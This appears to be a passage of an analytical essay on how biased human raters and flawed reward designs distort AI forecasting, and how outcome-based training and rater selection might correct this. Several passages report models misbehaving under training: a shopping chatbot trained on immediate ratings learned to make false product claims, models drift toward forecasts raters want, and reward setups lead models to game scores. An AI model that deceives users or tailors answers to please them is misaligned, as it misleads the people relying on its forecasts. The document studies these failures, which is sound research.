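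But payment also makes people try harder. *Incentivizing Inflation Expectations* (Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues, 2024), a companion experiment, found that paying for accuracy lowered people's overestimates of inflation by 3.4 percentage points and reduced disagreement by a third. It also closed the gap between men's forecasts and women's, which were higher. Women were presumably not giving higher figures to support a political side, so some of the error that payment removes must come from guesswork or haste. Partisanship and guesswork can also combine. Someone who doesn't know the inflation rate and dislikes the president may give a high figure because it comes to mind first, without privately believing a different one.

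Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025) found support for this kind of motivated guessing. Commercial surveys often include features that encourage people to guess, and partisan gaps were about 40% smaller on questions without them. They take this as evidence against the view that knowledgeable partisans deliberately mark the wrong answer. By contrast, Prior and colleagues had found that payment or an appeal for accuracy reduced bias among people who knew a lot about politics but made no difference among those who knew little. The dispute is unresolved, but a form for raters can easily allow for both possibilities by including "I have no idea" among the answers.

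The 2008 survey also tested a treatment that is more useful to developers than payment. Prior and colleagues showed a third group a message explaining that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was really important to the research. Bias was 9.9 points with no treatment, 3.8 with payment and 3.4 with the message. These estimates are imprecise, and the true effect of either treatment could be much smaller. Still, if a polite request reduces bias about as much as paying $2 an answer, developers should try the request first. Both treatments lost about half their effect when the questions mentioned President Bush by name, although that drop could have been chance. This weakness matters for election forecasts because they can hardly avoid naming the parties.

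The bias that remains after payment is harder to address. Graham's paid participants spent longer on the questions and looked up more information, yet Democrats and Republicans still disagreed almost as much as before. He concludes that most of the gap was genuine. Professional forecasters show some of this bias too. Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2025) quotes a paper by Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert on economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey. When a Republican was president, Republican-affiliated forecasters predicted growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher than Democratic-affiliated ones did, and the Republicans' forecasts were less accurate. The bias did not extend to forecasts of inflation or unemployment. These forecasters have reputations to protect, although boldness may help a reputation as well as accuracy.

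A reasonable estimate is that paying people for accuracy removes between a quarter and a half of a partisan gap, though the effect could be larger or smaller. Training can undo much of that benefit. In the earlier example, with a 60% majority of raters and a penalty weight β of 0.1, the trained model gave the agreeable forecast 98% of the time. If payment removes a third of the reward gap, the model still gives that forecast 94% of the time, and if it removes half, 88%. Less biased raters make a large difference only if their remaining bias is small or training magnifies it less.

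### Payment before the outcome, or without one

Paying raters for accuracy requires a known outcome. Whether a treatment will arrive by 2040 won't be known soon enough to pay them, and what inflation would have been under a losing candidate can never be observed. Economists and psychologists have therefore designed payments that depend on what other people report.

The first, peer prediction, comes from *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005) by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser. It uses one rater's report to forecast another's and pays the first rater for the accuracy of that forecast. Suppose two raters study different evidence about R, and each finds it either favourable or unfavourable. The developer knows that one rater's evidence is favourable 70% of the time when the other's is, and 30% of the time when the other's is not. If the first rater reports "favourable", the developer forecasts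 a 70% chance that her colleague will also report "favourable", and scores that forecast with the Brier rule. A rater who saw favourable evidence and reports it expects a score of 0.21. If she reports "unfavourable" instead, the forecast becomes 30% and her expected score worsens to 0.37, so honesty is her best choice as long as her colleague is honest.

The method requires the developer to know how closely the raters' evidence is related, which is hard to know for a new election. It also has a second stable outcome, in which both raters always report "favourable" without looking at any evidence. Each 70% forecast then comes true and each rater scores 0.09, which is better than honest raters can do.

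Prelec's (2004) *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* does not rely on the developer's knowledge. It asks each person for their own answer and for the share of others who will give each answer. People score higher if their own answer is more common than the group predicted, and if they predict the shares accurately. Suppose 40 of 100 raters think R will win, but the group typically predicted that 30 would think so. Those 40 each score ln(40/30), or 0.29, for their answers. The other 60 each score ln(60/70), or −0.15, even though they are the majority.

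Rewarding answers that are "surprisingly common" encourages honesty because people treat their own opinion as a sample of what others think. A rater who believes R will win therefore expects more people to share that opinion than someone who disagrees with her would. The group's average prediction includes the lower estimates of those who disagree, so she should expect her true opinion to be more common than the group predicts. Prelec proved that if everyone else is truthful, telling the truth is her best choice. The proof assumes a large group whose members start from the same prior and differ only in the opinions they have formed. Partisans who have followed different news for years don't fit that description well.

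Reciprocal scoring is a simpler method in which forecasters predict what other forecasters will predict (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, *Reciprocal Scoring*, 2021). Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might work. Teams rewarded for matching one another need a common answer to aim for, and if they all expect each other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural choice. In an experiment on questions with checkable answers, people working under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as people working under a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, proposes the method for top forecasters on subjects that are hard to score objectively, such as long-range scenarios, and as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores.

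As in Prendergast's theory of yes men, reciprocal scoring works only if people have no clue to each other's answers besides the evidence. People who rate AI forecasts would usually have one, because they would all see the same forecast. If it gives R a 65% chance, they could most easily match each other by answering 65%, so they would be paid for agreeing with the model they are supposed to judge. To prevent this, the developer would have to collect their estimates before showing them the forecast.

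### A panel with one shared bias

Suppose every member of a panel supports R. The evidence points to 40%, but wishful thinking has led nearly all of them to believe 55%. One member has worked through the polls carefully and arrived at 40%, and also knows what the others think.

If the developer waits for the outcome and uses the Brier score, where lower is better, the one unbiased member does best to report her honest 40%. She expects a score of 0.24 and the others get about 0.26 on average, so over enough elections the developer could discover who was right. Under reciprocal scoring, she does best to match the others' biased 55%, because reporting 40% would guarantee her a squared error of 0.0225.

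The truth serum can penalise her just as heavily. Suppose panel members answer whether R is more likely than not to win, and 80% say yes. If they predicted that share correctly, neither answer earns a bonus, and the scores don't reveal the panel's optimistic bias. If they predicted only 70%, yes is more common than expected and scores 0.13, while her honest no scores −0.41. Peer prediction has the same weakness, since two people who see everything as favourable to R will reliably agree with each other.

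These methods use no information from outside the panel, so they can discourage errors that members don't share but can't detect an error that members have in common. On a panel drawn from both parties, a supporter who reports 65% to show loyalty while expecting the median to be 45% loses money. Careless answers lose money in the same way. Methods without an outcome can therefore achieve much of the reduction in expressive answering that accuracy pay does, but they don't correct sincere wishful thinking if most of the panel has the same wish. The experiment by Karger and colleagues is encouraging about forecasters who try to be accurate and expect others to do the same, but that is a strong assumption to make about partisans a month before a vote.

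### How contests reward dishonest forecasts

A contest with a prize for the best forecaster changes what forecasters should report, even when it uses a proper scoring rule. A developer might choose a contest over paying everyone by score because the prize seems like a stronger incentive.

If ten raters all believe that R has a 40% chance, compete on that question alone and all state 40%, they tie, and each has a one-in-ten chance of winning the prize by lot. If one of them states 39% instead, she beats the others whenever R loses, so her chance of winning rises to 60%. Someone else might then try 38%, and another 41% in the hope that R wins, until the contest has a spread of forecasts that nobody believes. Longer contests weaken this effect but don't remove it. Against many rivals of similar skill, honest forecasts usually earn a respectable rank but rarely first place, so a rater who cares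 only about first place has reason to take some risks.

Ranking people against one another can also discourage cooperation. GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes leaderboards that rank forecasters by their accuracy relative to others on the same set of questions. Subtracting the others' average score from a forecaster's own does not by itself reward dishonest forecasts, because her forecast doesn't affect their scores. But a forecaster who finds an important poll can lower her rivals' relative scores by keeping it to herself, whereas a developer would want raters to share it.

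A less obvious distortion affects questions that can close early, such as whether a ceasefire will begin by a certain date. Suppose the question is open for at most two days. A forecaster gives a 20% chance that the ceasefire begins on the first day, 20% that it begins on the second and 60% that it begins on neither, so her honest forecast on the first day is 40%. The contest averages her daily Brier scores over the days the question was open. If the ceasefire begins on the first day, that day's forecast is her whole score, but otherwise it is only half. The early yes therefore counts double, and her best first forecast is

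(0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × ½) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × ½ + 0.6 × ½) = 50%

This exaggerates the chance of a ceasefire by ten points, even though she isn't hoping for a particular outcome in the war and every daily score is proper. The organiser can avoid the problem by giving each day's forecast the same weight, no matter how early the question closes.

Paying each rater according to her own score removes the incentive to compete for first place. If the budget is too small for that, a raffle in which better scores earn more tickets has nearly the same effect, because in a large group one person's tickets hardly affect anyone else's chances. The raffle also suits cautious raters, who might otherwise move their forecasts towards 50% to avoid a bad result.

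Developers can make the same mistake when they choose between versions of a model. Suppose a developer tests a hundred versions on thirty seats in one national election and keeps the version with the best average Brier score. The seats are not independent, because a late national swing moves most of them together. If R does unexpectedly well, the best-scoring version will probably be one that overstated R's chances everywhere, and the developer will have selected the forecasts that R's supporters wanted without asking any of them for feedback.

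## Rewards that wait for the outcome

Ratings collected before an election reward whatever raters like or believe at the time. A developer can instead base the reward on the outcome. One way is to wait for the result and show it to raters before they judge the forecasts. Another is to show them a simulated result, which avoids the wait. A third is to have a computer score each forecast against the actual result, without raters.

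### Judging forecasts after the result

Suppose raters compare the 65% and 40% forecasts the morning after the election. If R lost, a supporter who would have chosen 65% the day before can see that 40% was closer, which limits how much her hopes can affect her choice.

Knowing the result introduces a different error, outcome bias, which is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what anyone could have known at the time. A surgeon who recommends an operation that 95% of patients survive may have given good advice even if the patient dies. Similarly, 40% may have been the best possible forecast of R's chances in an election that R went on to win.

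Outcome bias favours exaggeration when raters compare probabilities. Suppose R's true chance is 60%, and the model offers an honest 60% and an agreeable 80%. R wins 60 of 100 such elections, so raters who always choose the forecast closer to the outcome prefer 80% in 60 cases and 60% in the other 40. As in the earlier example with a 60% majority and a penalty weight β of 0.1, the trained model would give 80% about 98% of the time. These raters know the result and don't care who won, yet they train the model to overstate R's chances. If the model could state any number, these raters would push every forecast above 50% towards 100% and every forecast below 50% towards 0%.

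People seem to judge forecasts partly by whether they named the winner. Suppose one pundit predicts that R will win by 10 points, another predicts that R will lose by 1, and R wins by 3. The second was closer, but in experiments with pairs like this, people tend to prefer the first. This preference is sometimes reasonable, because who wins an election usually matters more than the margin.

*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports a related pattern in 16 studies of single-number predictions. In one study, 250 people saw how many spotted petals each of 35 flowers had, from zero to five, and predicted the number on the next flower. The average was 3.2, but 68% of participants predicted five or close to it, because five was the most common number. That gave them the best chance of being exactly right but made their errors larger when they were wrong. In two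 other studies, participants who were better with numbers were more likely to predict the most common value, so confusion probably doesn't explain the result.

According to INFORMS's *People Care More About Being Right Than Avoiding Mistakes, New Study Finds*, participants' satisfaction dropped sharply when a prediction went from perfect to slightly wrong, and much less as the error grew further. Only a probability of 0% or 100% can exactly match a yes-or-no outcome, so raters who judged probabilities this way would reward certainty.

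Confidence may also affect how often people think a forecaster was right. Participants in Price et al. (2004) tended to prefer an overconfident adviser to a reasonably well-calibrated one. In one experiment, an adviser's confidence influenced how many correct judgements participants thought the adviser had made.

A developer could ask raters to score each forecast on a scale that heavily penalizes confident mistakes, instead of asking them to choose between two forecasts. Raters who did this correctly would be calculating the Brier score by hand, which a computer can do more cheaply.

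### Simulated hindsight

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed showing raters a simulated future before they rate an answer. In their main task, a chatbot advises a shopper on three products. Only the chatbot can see a table of features and prices. After the conversation, the shopper buys a product or decides not to. A language model then simulates what follows, such as the shopper discovering that a new television lacks the 8K resolution they needed. The evaluator chooses the better of two conversations only after this simulation. The rest of the training is ordinary RLHF or DPO.

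During training, Liang and colleagues used a language model as both shopper and evaluator, and collected 10,000 comparisons for each of three tasks. They scored the true value of a purchase as −1 if the product lacked the required feature, 0 if the shopper bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. One chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to make false claims about the products. Satisfaction averaged 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the value of the purchases averaged −0.71. Training with simulated hindsight lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised the value to 0.18.

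The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with chatbots trained each way. Participants rated the chatbot twice, before and after those who bought a product learned whether it met their needs.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
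| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers who chose to return the product) | 64% | 23% |

Before people learned the outcome, they rated a chatbot that misled them almost the same as one that helped them. This is the strongest evidence here that delaying a rating can improve it, although a false claim about a television is much easier to recognise afterwards than a poor probability estimate.

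Liang and colleagues also proved a theorem about how much of the future a rater needs to see. They assume that the benefits of an answer arrive in steps, and that each step counts for γ (gamma) times as much as the one before. A rater who sees N steps can misjudge the difference in value between two answers by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible benefits in one step. If γ is 0.9 and benefits range from 0 to 1, this limit falls from 9 when N is 0 to 3.1 when N is 10 and 0.05 when N is 50. With enough hindsight, a rater's choices therefore come as close as one likes to those of someone who sees the whole future.

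The theorem concerns how far ahead the rater can see and assumes that what she sees is true. The simulator can look up whether a television has 8K resolution in the table of features, but it has to forecast the result of a future election. If R wins 65% of the simulated elections, even a proper scoring rule will train the model to predict 65%, whatever R's real chance is.

Liang and colleagues point out that errors in the simulation don't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. This is an advantage over immediate ratings, but it doesn't help if the simulator is already biased towards the outcome the rater wants. In the earlier example, biased ratings raised a model's average forecast for R from 52.5% to 62%. If the developer used that model as the simulator, R would win 62% of the simulated elections, and the hindsight ratings would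 confirm the bias. When Liang and colleagues ran the simulation with the chatbot's own, smaller model, the value of purchases fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. However, that simulator was only less accurate, not consistently biased towards one side.

The method looks more promising where good records can replace simulated outcomes. For a prognosis, a developer could draw survival times from the records of similar patients and use the language model only to simulate what the patient does after hearing the forecast. Raters would then see what happens to patients who plan their lives around a survival estimate that is too high.

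### Letting the result supply the reward

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters to make predictions without using human raters. They took 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket and picked a random date for each while it was open. The model read news headlines from before that date and stated a probability. Its reward was the negative of its Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). In a second round, they added 100,000 automatically generated questions.

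Averaging seven forecasts per question, the trained model scored 0.190 on 1,265 later questions (lower is better), compared with 0.215 for the model before training and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, which was probably at least ten times larger. A well-calibrated forecaster would have to shift every forecast by 16 percentage points to worsen its score by as much as this training improved it. Training on outcomes can therefore matter more than a modest bias among raters. But Polymarket's prices scored 0.151, so the model was still much less accurate than the people betting on the same questions.

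Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used short-answer questions instead of yes-or-no questions, because a model can get half of the yes-or-no kind right with bad reasoning. They had language models turn about 248,000 news articles into about 52,000 questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. The forecasting model gave an answer and the probability that it was right.

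When Chandak and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the stated probabilities became worse than useless by their score. When they used only a version of the Brier score, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, because a correct but unlikely guess earned so little. Their final reward was the Brier-based score plus a point for a correct answer. That point doesn't depend on the stated probability, so it doesn't reward exaggerated confidence. On 302 questions from May to August 2025, their 8-billion-parameter model got a better Brier-based score than OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS.

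*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models in real time. Every evening at 20:00, the system collects about 500 questions that should resolve the next day. The model searches the web and makes forecasts, which the system stores. At 20:30 the next evening, the system looks up the results, calculates the rewards and updates the model. After eight days, all three small models that Han and colleagues trained had improved in accuracy, Brier score and calibration.

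In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked a model to forecast the same event on several dates before it resolved, so that each outcome could score several forecasts. Their 1,028 events provided 3,965 forecasts to score. At each date, the model searched only the news published by then. On a test called Forecast-Dojo, this training lowered the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626, while training on one date per event lowered it only to 0.668. These scores are not comparable with the earlier ones because many of the questions have several options and the score adds up the errors across them. Giving every option the same probability would score 0.771.

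Ye and colleagues also tested where the improvement came from by giving different models the same sets of articles. Using the articles the trained model found improved scores by 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one. So most of the gain came from turning evidence into probabilities, the step where raters have the least to check.

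### Past questions and leaked answers

Most of this training involved no waiting, because the questions were about events that had already happened but came after the model's training text ended. If that text stops in 2023, for example, it doesn't include the results of the 2024 elections, but the developer can look them up. The developer can therefore ask thousands of questions about 2024 and score the answers at once.

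Past questions are usable only if their answers don't leak to the model. Most obviously, the result may already be in the model's training data, so newer models have fewer usable past questions, as Lee and colleagues note. Search results can also leak answers, because websites revise old articles without changing the date. The wording of a question can give away part of the answer too. For example, asking who parliament will confirm on 17 July reveals that there will be a confirmation.

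The choice of questions can leak information even when every question is well written. Suppose a developer in 2026 collects questions about whether various wars will end by 2030 and keeps only those that have already resolved. All of them resolved yes, because these questions can't resolve no before the deadline. A model trained on them would learn to forecast peace with near certainty. Turtel and colleagues avoided this in their test by using only questions whose original closing date had passed.

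Questions that leak their answers can inflate test scores and also make a model worse at forecasting. Over 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues first selected contained the answer in their text. When they trained a model on 30,000 questions without removing the leaks, its forecasts got worse, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer instead of weighing evidence. After they removed the leaks, training improved its forecasts. Training on 10,000 questions that had also passed all their other quality checks worked better than training on 30,000 with only the leaks removed.

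Real-time training avoids the problem because nobody knows the answers yet. But it again requires waiting for outcomes, so Han and colleagues trained only on questions that resolve within a day. Few charged questions resolve that quickly, apart from those asked on the eve of a vote.

Past questions also come from a limited period. Lee and colleagues warn that a model trained on economic forecasts from a boom may do badly in a recession. Likewise, if governing parties lost most of the elections in the training period, the model may learn to underestimate their chances, and its forecasts would favor their opponents for years afterwards.

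### How little one result shows

Results don't depend on what a rater hopes, but they are very noisy. Take the election in which R's true chance is 60%. The expected Brier scores are

honest 60%: 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24

agreeable 80%: 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28

The honest forecast scores 0.04 better on average, but on any single question the 80% forecast gets the better score 60% of the time. The 80% forecast scores 0.12 better when R wins and 0.28 worse when R loses, so the gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.196. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average gap is 0.196/√n, so it takes about 96 questions for the expected gap of 0.04 to equal two standard errors.

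After ten such questions, the honest forecaster would be ahead 62% of the time, tied 21% and behind 17%. Smaller exaggerations take many more questions to detect. The number needed is 16q(1 − q)/d², where q is the true chance and d is the exaggeration, so an exaggeration of 10 points takes 384 questions and one of 5 points takes 1,536.

Training can still work despite this noise if there are enough questions. Exaggerated predictions score better by chance on some questions and worse on others, and over 50,000 questions most of these effects cancel out. Asking more raters, by contrast, doesn't remove a bias they share.

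Elections are too rare for this to help much, and questions about the same election are not independent. If the outcomes in n seats have a pairwise correlation of ρ (rho), they carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent outcomes. With ρ at 0.3, thirty seats are equivalent to about three independent outcomes, and even a thousand seats are equivalent to fewer than three and a half. A developer would need about 31 national elections of thirty seats each to match 96 independent questions. Repeated forecasts of one event, as in Ye and colleagues' method, have the same limitation. The model learns from them how to forecast at different dates, but an upset counts against all of them.

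Lee and colleagues suggest using prediction-market prices as rewards when similar events are rare. A price is much less noisy than a result, but it can be consistently too high or too low. Xu and colleagues mention thin trading and herding among the causes, and partisans may also bet on the side they support. If a price is always 5 points too high, the average of actual results becomes the better guide only after about 96 comparable elections, or nearly four centuries of American presidential elections. For events this rare, a slightly biased price may be the best reward available, as long as the developer checks prices against results on more frequent events.

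### Why training can drift towards certainty

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, can turn a proper scoring rule into an improper one. The model makes several forecasts for the same question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If the group has only two forecasts, the better one therefore gets +1 and the worse one −1, however large or small the gap between them. The 80% forecast then gains as much when R wins as it loses when R doesn't. Since R wins 60% of the time, training wrongly favours that forecast, as do raters who always choose the closer one.

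Bereket and Leskovec demonstrated the resulting overconfidence in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), and Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to questions with several options. Their formula shows which probability the standard version rewards. For a yes-or-no question, a large group and forecasts that all lie close to p, it reduces to

rewarded odds = [q / (1 − q)] × [p / (1 − p)]

If the true chance and the forecast are both 60%, the rewarded odds are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or a probability of 69%. Once forecasts rise to 69%, the rewarded probability becomes 77%, then 84%, and continues towards 100%. If the true chance is below 50%, forecasts drift towards zero.

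Turtel and colleagues observed this in practice. With standard GRPO and no other safeguards, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. The model trained with standard GRPO gave a probability of exactly zero that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times in a press appearance, although it had described this in its reasoning as only extremely unlikely. Ye and colleagues found that the division made Brier scores worse but hardly changed how often the option the model rated most likely was right, so a developer who tracked only correct calls would not notice the problem.

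Drift can still happen after the division is removed. A model that sees the same questions repeatedly can memorise the results, and the best forecast for a memorised result is 0% or 100%. Turtel and colleagues therefore used each question only once.

### Questions that resolve late, badly or never

Missing results can also bias a model trained on outcomes if yes and no answers go missing at different rates. Han and colleagues discarded the 35.65% of their questions for which they could not retrieve an answer at the scheduled time. Newspapers report a ceasefire at once but may not report that there was none. Suppose ceasefires happen in 30% of cases, and the system finds the answer for 90% of those but only 53% of the rest. It would discard about 36% of the questions, and 42% of the remaining ones would have resolved yes. A model trained on them would overstate the chance of a ceasefire by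 12 points, in the direction many users would prefer.

Missing results do more damage if the developer still gives raters' approval some weight, because approval arrives for every forecast. In the earlier example, with a fifth of the weight on approval, the best report for a true chance of 40% was 46%. If only a share c of questions is ever scored, the formula becomes

p = q + wa / (2(1 − w)c)

With c at 40%, the best report rises to 56%. If only one question in twenty resolves, it rises to 100%.

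A conditional question such as "If R wins, will unemployment exceed 6% a year later?" gets no score if R loses. When R has a 40% chance of winning, most such forecasts are never scored, so a model trained partly on approval could give R's opponents the forecast they fear and R's supporters the one they hope for, with little risk of a lower score. The questions that are scored are also an unrepresentative sample. If R tends to win when the economy is already weak, unemployment after R's wins doesn't necessarily show the effect of R's policies.

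On charged subjects, people may also dispute the result. A losing party may reject the count, and two governments may disagree about whether a ceasefire has begun. Someone has to decide what happened, and training then rewards the model for predicting that decision. If the people or models that resolve yes-or-no questions get one answer in ten wrong at random, the model scores best by reporting 82% when the true chance is 90%. If their errors favour one side, the model's predictions will too. Automated resolution needs particular care because a language model trained on human ratings might resolve ambiguous cases the way its raters would have liked.

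Other outcomes, such as whether a treatment for Alzheimer's disease will arrive by 2040, are too far away to wait for. As a partial solution, Lee and colleagues suggest scoring an old forecast against a newer one from a prediction market or the model itself. A forecast made in 2030 could draw on four more years of trials. But if the same hopes influence both forecasts, comparing them won't reveal that influence. For prognoses, a developer can use patients whose outcomes doctors have already recorded, but five-year survival figures describe people who fell ill at least five years ago and may have received worse treatment than patients do now.

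### Forecasts that affect the result

A widely read forecast can change the event it describes. If people expect a recession, they may spend less and help cause one. Suppose a model's forecast p moves the true chance of a recession to 0.2 + 0.6p. A forecast of 50% is then exactly right, with an expected Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A forecast of 100% moves the true chance to 80% and a forecast of 0% moves it to 20%, and both have an expected score of 0.20. These extreme forecasts are less accurate as probabilities, but they score better because they make the outcome more predictable.

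An election forecast can instead make its own outcome less likely, if supporters of a party that looks certain to win stay at home. Training on past questions avoids this problem, because the model's answers can't affect an event that is already over. If a popular chatbot were trained on its forecasts in real time, those forecasts could affect the events they predict. Xu and colleagues list this effect among the problems researchers still have to solve.

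### Reasons fitted to results

The trainer can see from a result which number did better, but not which part of the reasoning deserves the credit. If the 80% answer mentions R's large rallies and R wins, training reinforces the remark about rallies along with the number. Xu and colleagues warn that such rewards may encourage reasoning that rationalises outcomes. Irrelevant reasons should be rewarded and penalised about equally often over thousands of varied questions, but may not be over a handful of elections.

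Some developers therefore reward the explanation separately. In their larger runs, Turtel and colleagues used an automatic scorer that deducted points for gibberish and missing explanations and could add points for good ones. This helped keep the text readable, but the scorer can be biased too. If it gives higher scores to arguments for 80% than to equally good arguments for another forecast, some of the bias that the developer removed from the ratings comes back through the explanation.

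### From resolved questions to open ones

All four systems improved on questions outside their training, and some evidence suggests that the gains extend to longer waits. In Ye and colleagues' tests, training on several dates instead of one improved the Brier score by 0.017 for forecasts made within three days of the result and by 0.072 for those made more than two weeks before. This is encouraging, but questions about 2040 involve a much longer wait than two weeks.

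For questions that are still open, researchers can check only whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. For example, the chance that a war ends by 2027 can't exceed the chance that it ends by 2028. Chandak and colleagues ran such checks on questions extending to 2028 and found that training improved their model's results by 44% on one measure and 19% on another. Good forecasts must be consistent, but consistent forecasts can still be wrong. A model that gives R a 65% chance of winning and a 35% chance of not winning is consistent, even if R's true chance is 40%.

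A model may also learn to forecast well from neutral questions and still tailor its answers when a user reveals her hopes. Training with simulated hindsight had only a small effect on a related problem, the tendency of a model's answers to move with the user's preferences. Liang and colleagues' model scored 0.685 on a test of this tendency before training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training with hindsight, where lower is better.

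A developer could train a model not to tailor its forecasts to the user by adding a sentence such as "I really hope R wins" or "I really hope R loses" to past questions at random and scoring the forecasts as usual. Because the added hopes have no connection with the results, any shift towards them would worsen the expected score. Assigning stated beliefs at random would be riskier, because the model would learn to ignore every user's opinion, including that of a neuroscientist who has seen the trial data.

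## Choosing and weighting raters

Even a developer who trains a model on outcomes needs people to judge the wording of forecasts and to assess forecasts that won't resolve for years. The developer can choose those people more carefully, give some of their ratings less weight, or replace them with AI models. Which of these helps depends on what is wrong with the ratings. Well-informed raters, for example, have more accurate expectations, but they can still hope that party R wins.

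### Raters with a good track record

Some people forecast consistently better than others. The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team that recruited volunteers for a forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence agencies. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 of these volunteers on 199 events over two years. Forecasting skill was "surprisingly consistent" over time, and people with more cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness tended to forecast better.

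Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), a review of a book about the project, puts the correlation between accuracy in one year and the next at 0.65. Someone two standard deviations above average in the first year should therefore be about 1.3 standard deviations above average in the second. But the tournament had about 100 questions a year, and shorter tests are less reliable. If a developer tested raters on only 25 similar questions, the usual formula for test length suggests a correlation of about 0.32 between two such tests.

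In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues credited the project's success to training, teams and tracking. Training taught people to ask how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. Teams shared information and discussed their reasons. Tracking meant placing the top 2% of forecasters together in elite teams. These teams outperformed all the other groups, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*.

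*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* emphasises that superforecasters kept their lead for two years, rather than falling back towards the average as they would have if they had only been lucky. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that some did slip back, but about 70% remained superforecasters from one year to the next. Working in elite teams may have helped them, since members shared more news and asked each other more questions, which annotators working alone could not do.

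The evidence that training and teams improve forecasting is weaker than the evidence that skill persists. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* reanalyses the tournament with a model that estimates each person's underlying ability. It disputes the original conclusions about training and teams because the comparisons did not control for differences in method.

A good forecasting record shows that a rater's expectations are usually sound, but it can hide wishful thinking about a few subjects. Suppose a rater forecasts 100 events, ten of which involve her own party, and overstates her party's chances by ten points each time. This adds only 0.001 to her average Brier score, too little to notice. A developer should therefore score her separately on outcomes she wanted and outcomes she didn't.

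People who forecast well also may not be good at judging other people's forecasts, and the Good Judgment results above cover only people's own forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues studied tournament raters who made forecasts themselves, but their ratings of other people's reasons had a correlation of only 0.07 with accuracy. That figure covers all the raters, so it doesn't show whether the best forecasters were better judges.

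A developer could test raters by asking them to pick the more accurate of two old forecasts without telling them what happened. The test would have to be long. If a good judge was right 56% of the time and a poor one 52%, each would have to judge about 1,250 pairs before the difference reached two standard errors.

It may be better to ask skilled forecasters for their own probabilities than to have them vote for or against a model's forecast. The best AI systems now match superforecasters, so a superforecaster who rejects a model's forecast is about as likely to be wrong as the model. Averaging the two forecasts can reduce error in a way that choosing between them can't. If their errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of ten points, the error of the average has a standard deviation of about seven.

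### Does ability reduce motivated reasoning?

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, reported that people who are good with numbers were more easily misled by their politics than other people. They gave participants a difficult table of results, described either as a study of a skin-rash treatment or as a study of a gun ban.

*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of a table that is easy to misread. Crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75. It rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without it, so the table favours gun control. A hasty reader who compares only 223 with 107 would conclude that gun control increases crime.

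More numerate people did much better on the skin-rash version. On the gun version, answers split along party lines, and the split was widest among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their skill selectively, to reach the answer their side prefers. If that were true in general, choosing able raters would make partisan bias worse.

Later studies have mostly failed to reproduce this result. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) counted one independent replication (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results. In correspondence published on Andrew Gelman's blog in 2018, Kahan had objected to early claims of failure, arguing that such studies can be far too small or differ too much from the original.

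Stagnaro and colleagues designed their own study to answer that objection. They recruited a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, twice as many as in the original study, and confirmed with one of that study's authors that the sample was suitable. Participants read a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation. They were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. More numerate people answered more accurately, and their advantage was the same whether or not the correct answer suited their politics.

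On gun control, the subject of the original experiment, the partisan gap was 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half. This is the reverse of Kahan's pattern, although the difference between the halves could have been due to chance.

The study also helps separate wanting an outcome from expecting it, because it measured participants' prior beliefs about each policy. People were about 8 points more accurate when the answer suited their political identity and 6 points more accurate when it matched their prior beliefs, with each estimate adjusted for the other. Both causes seem to matter, although political identity may also reflect beliefs that the survey did not measure.

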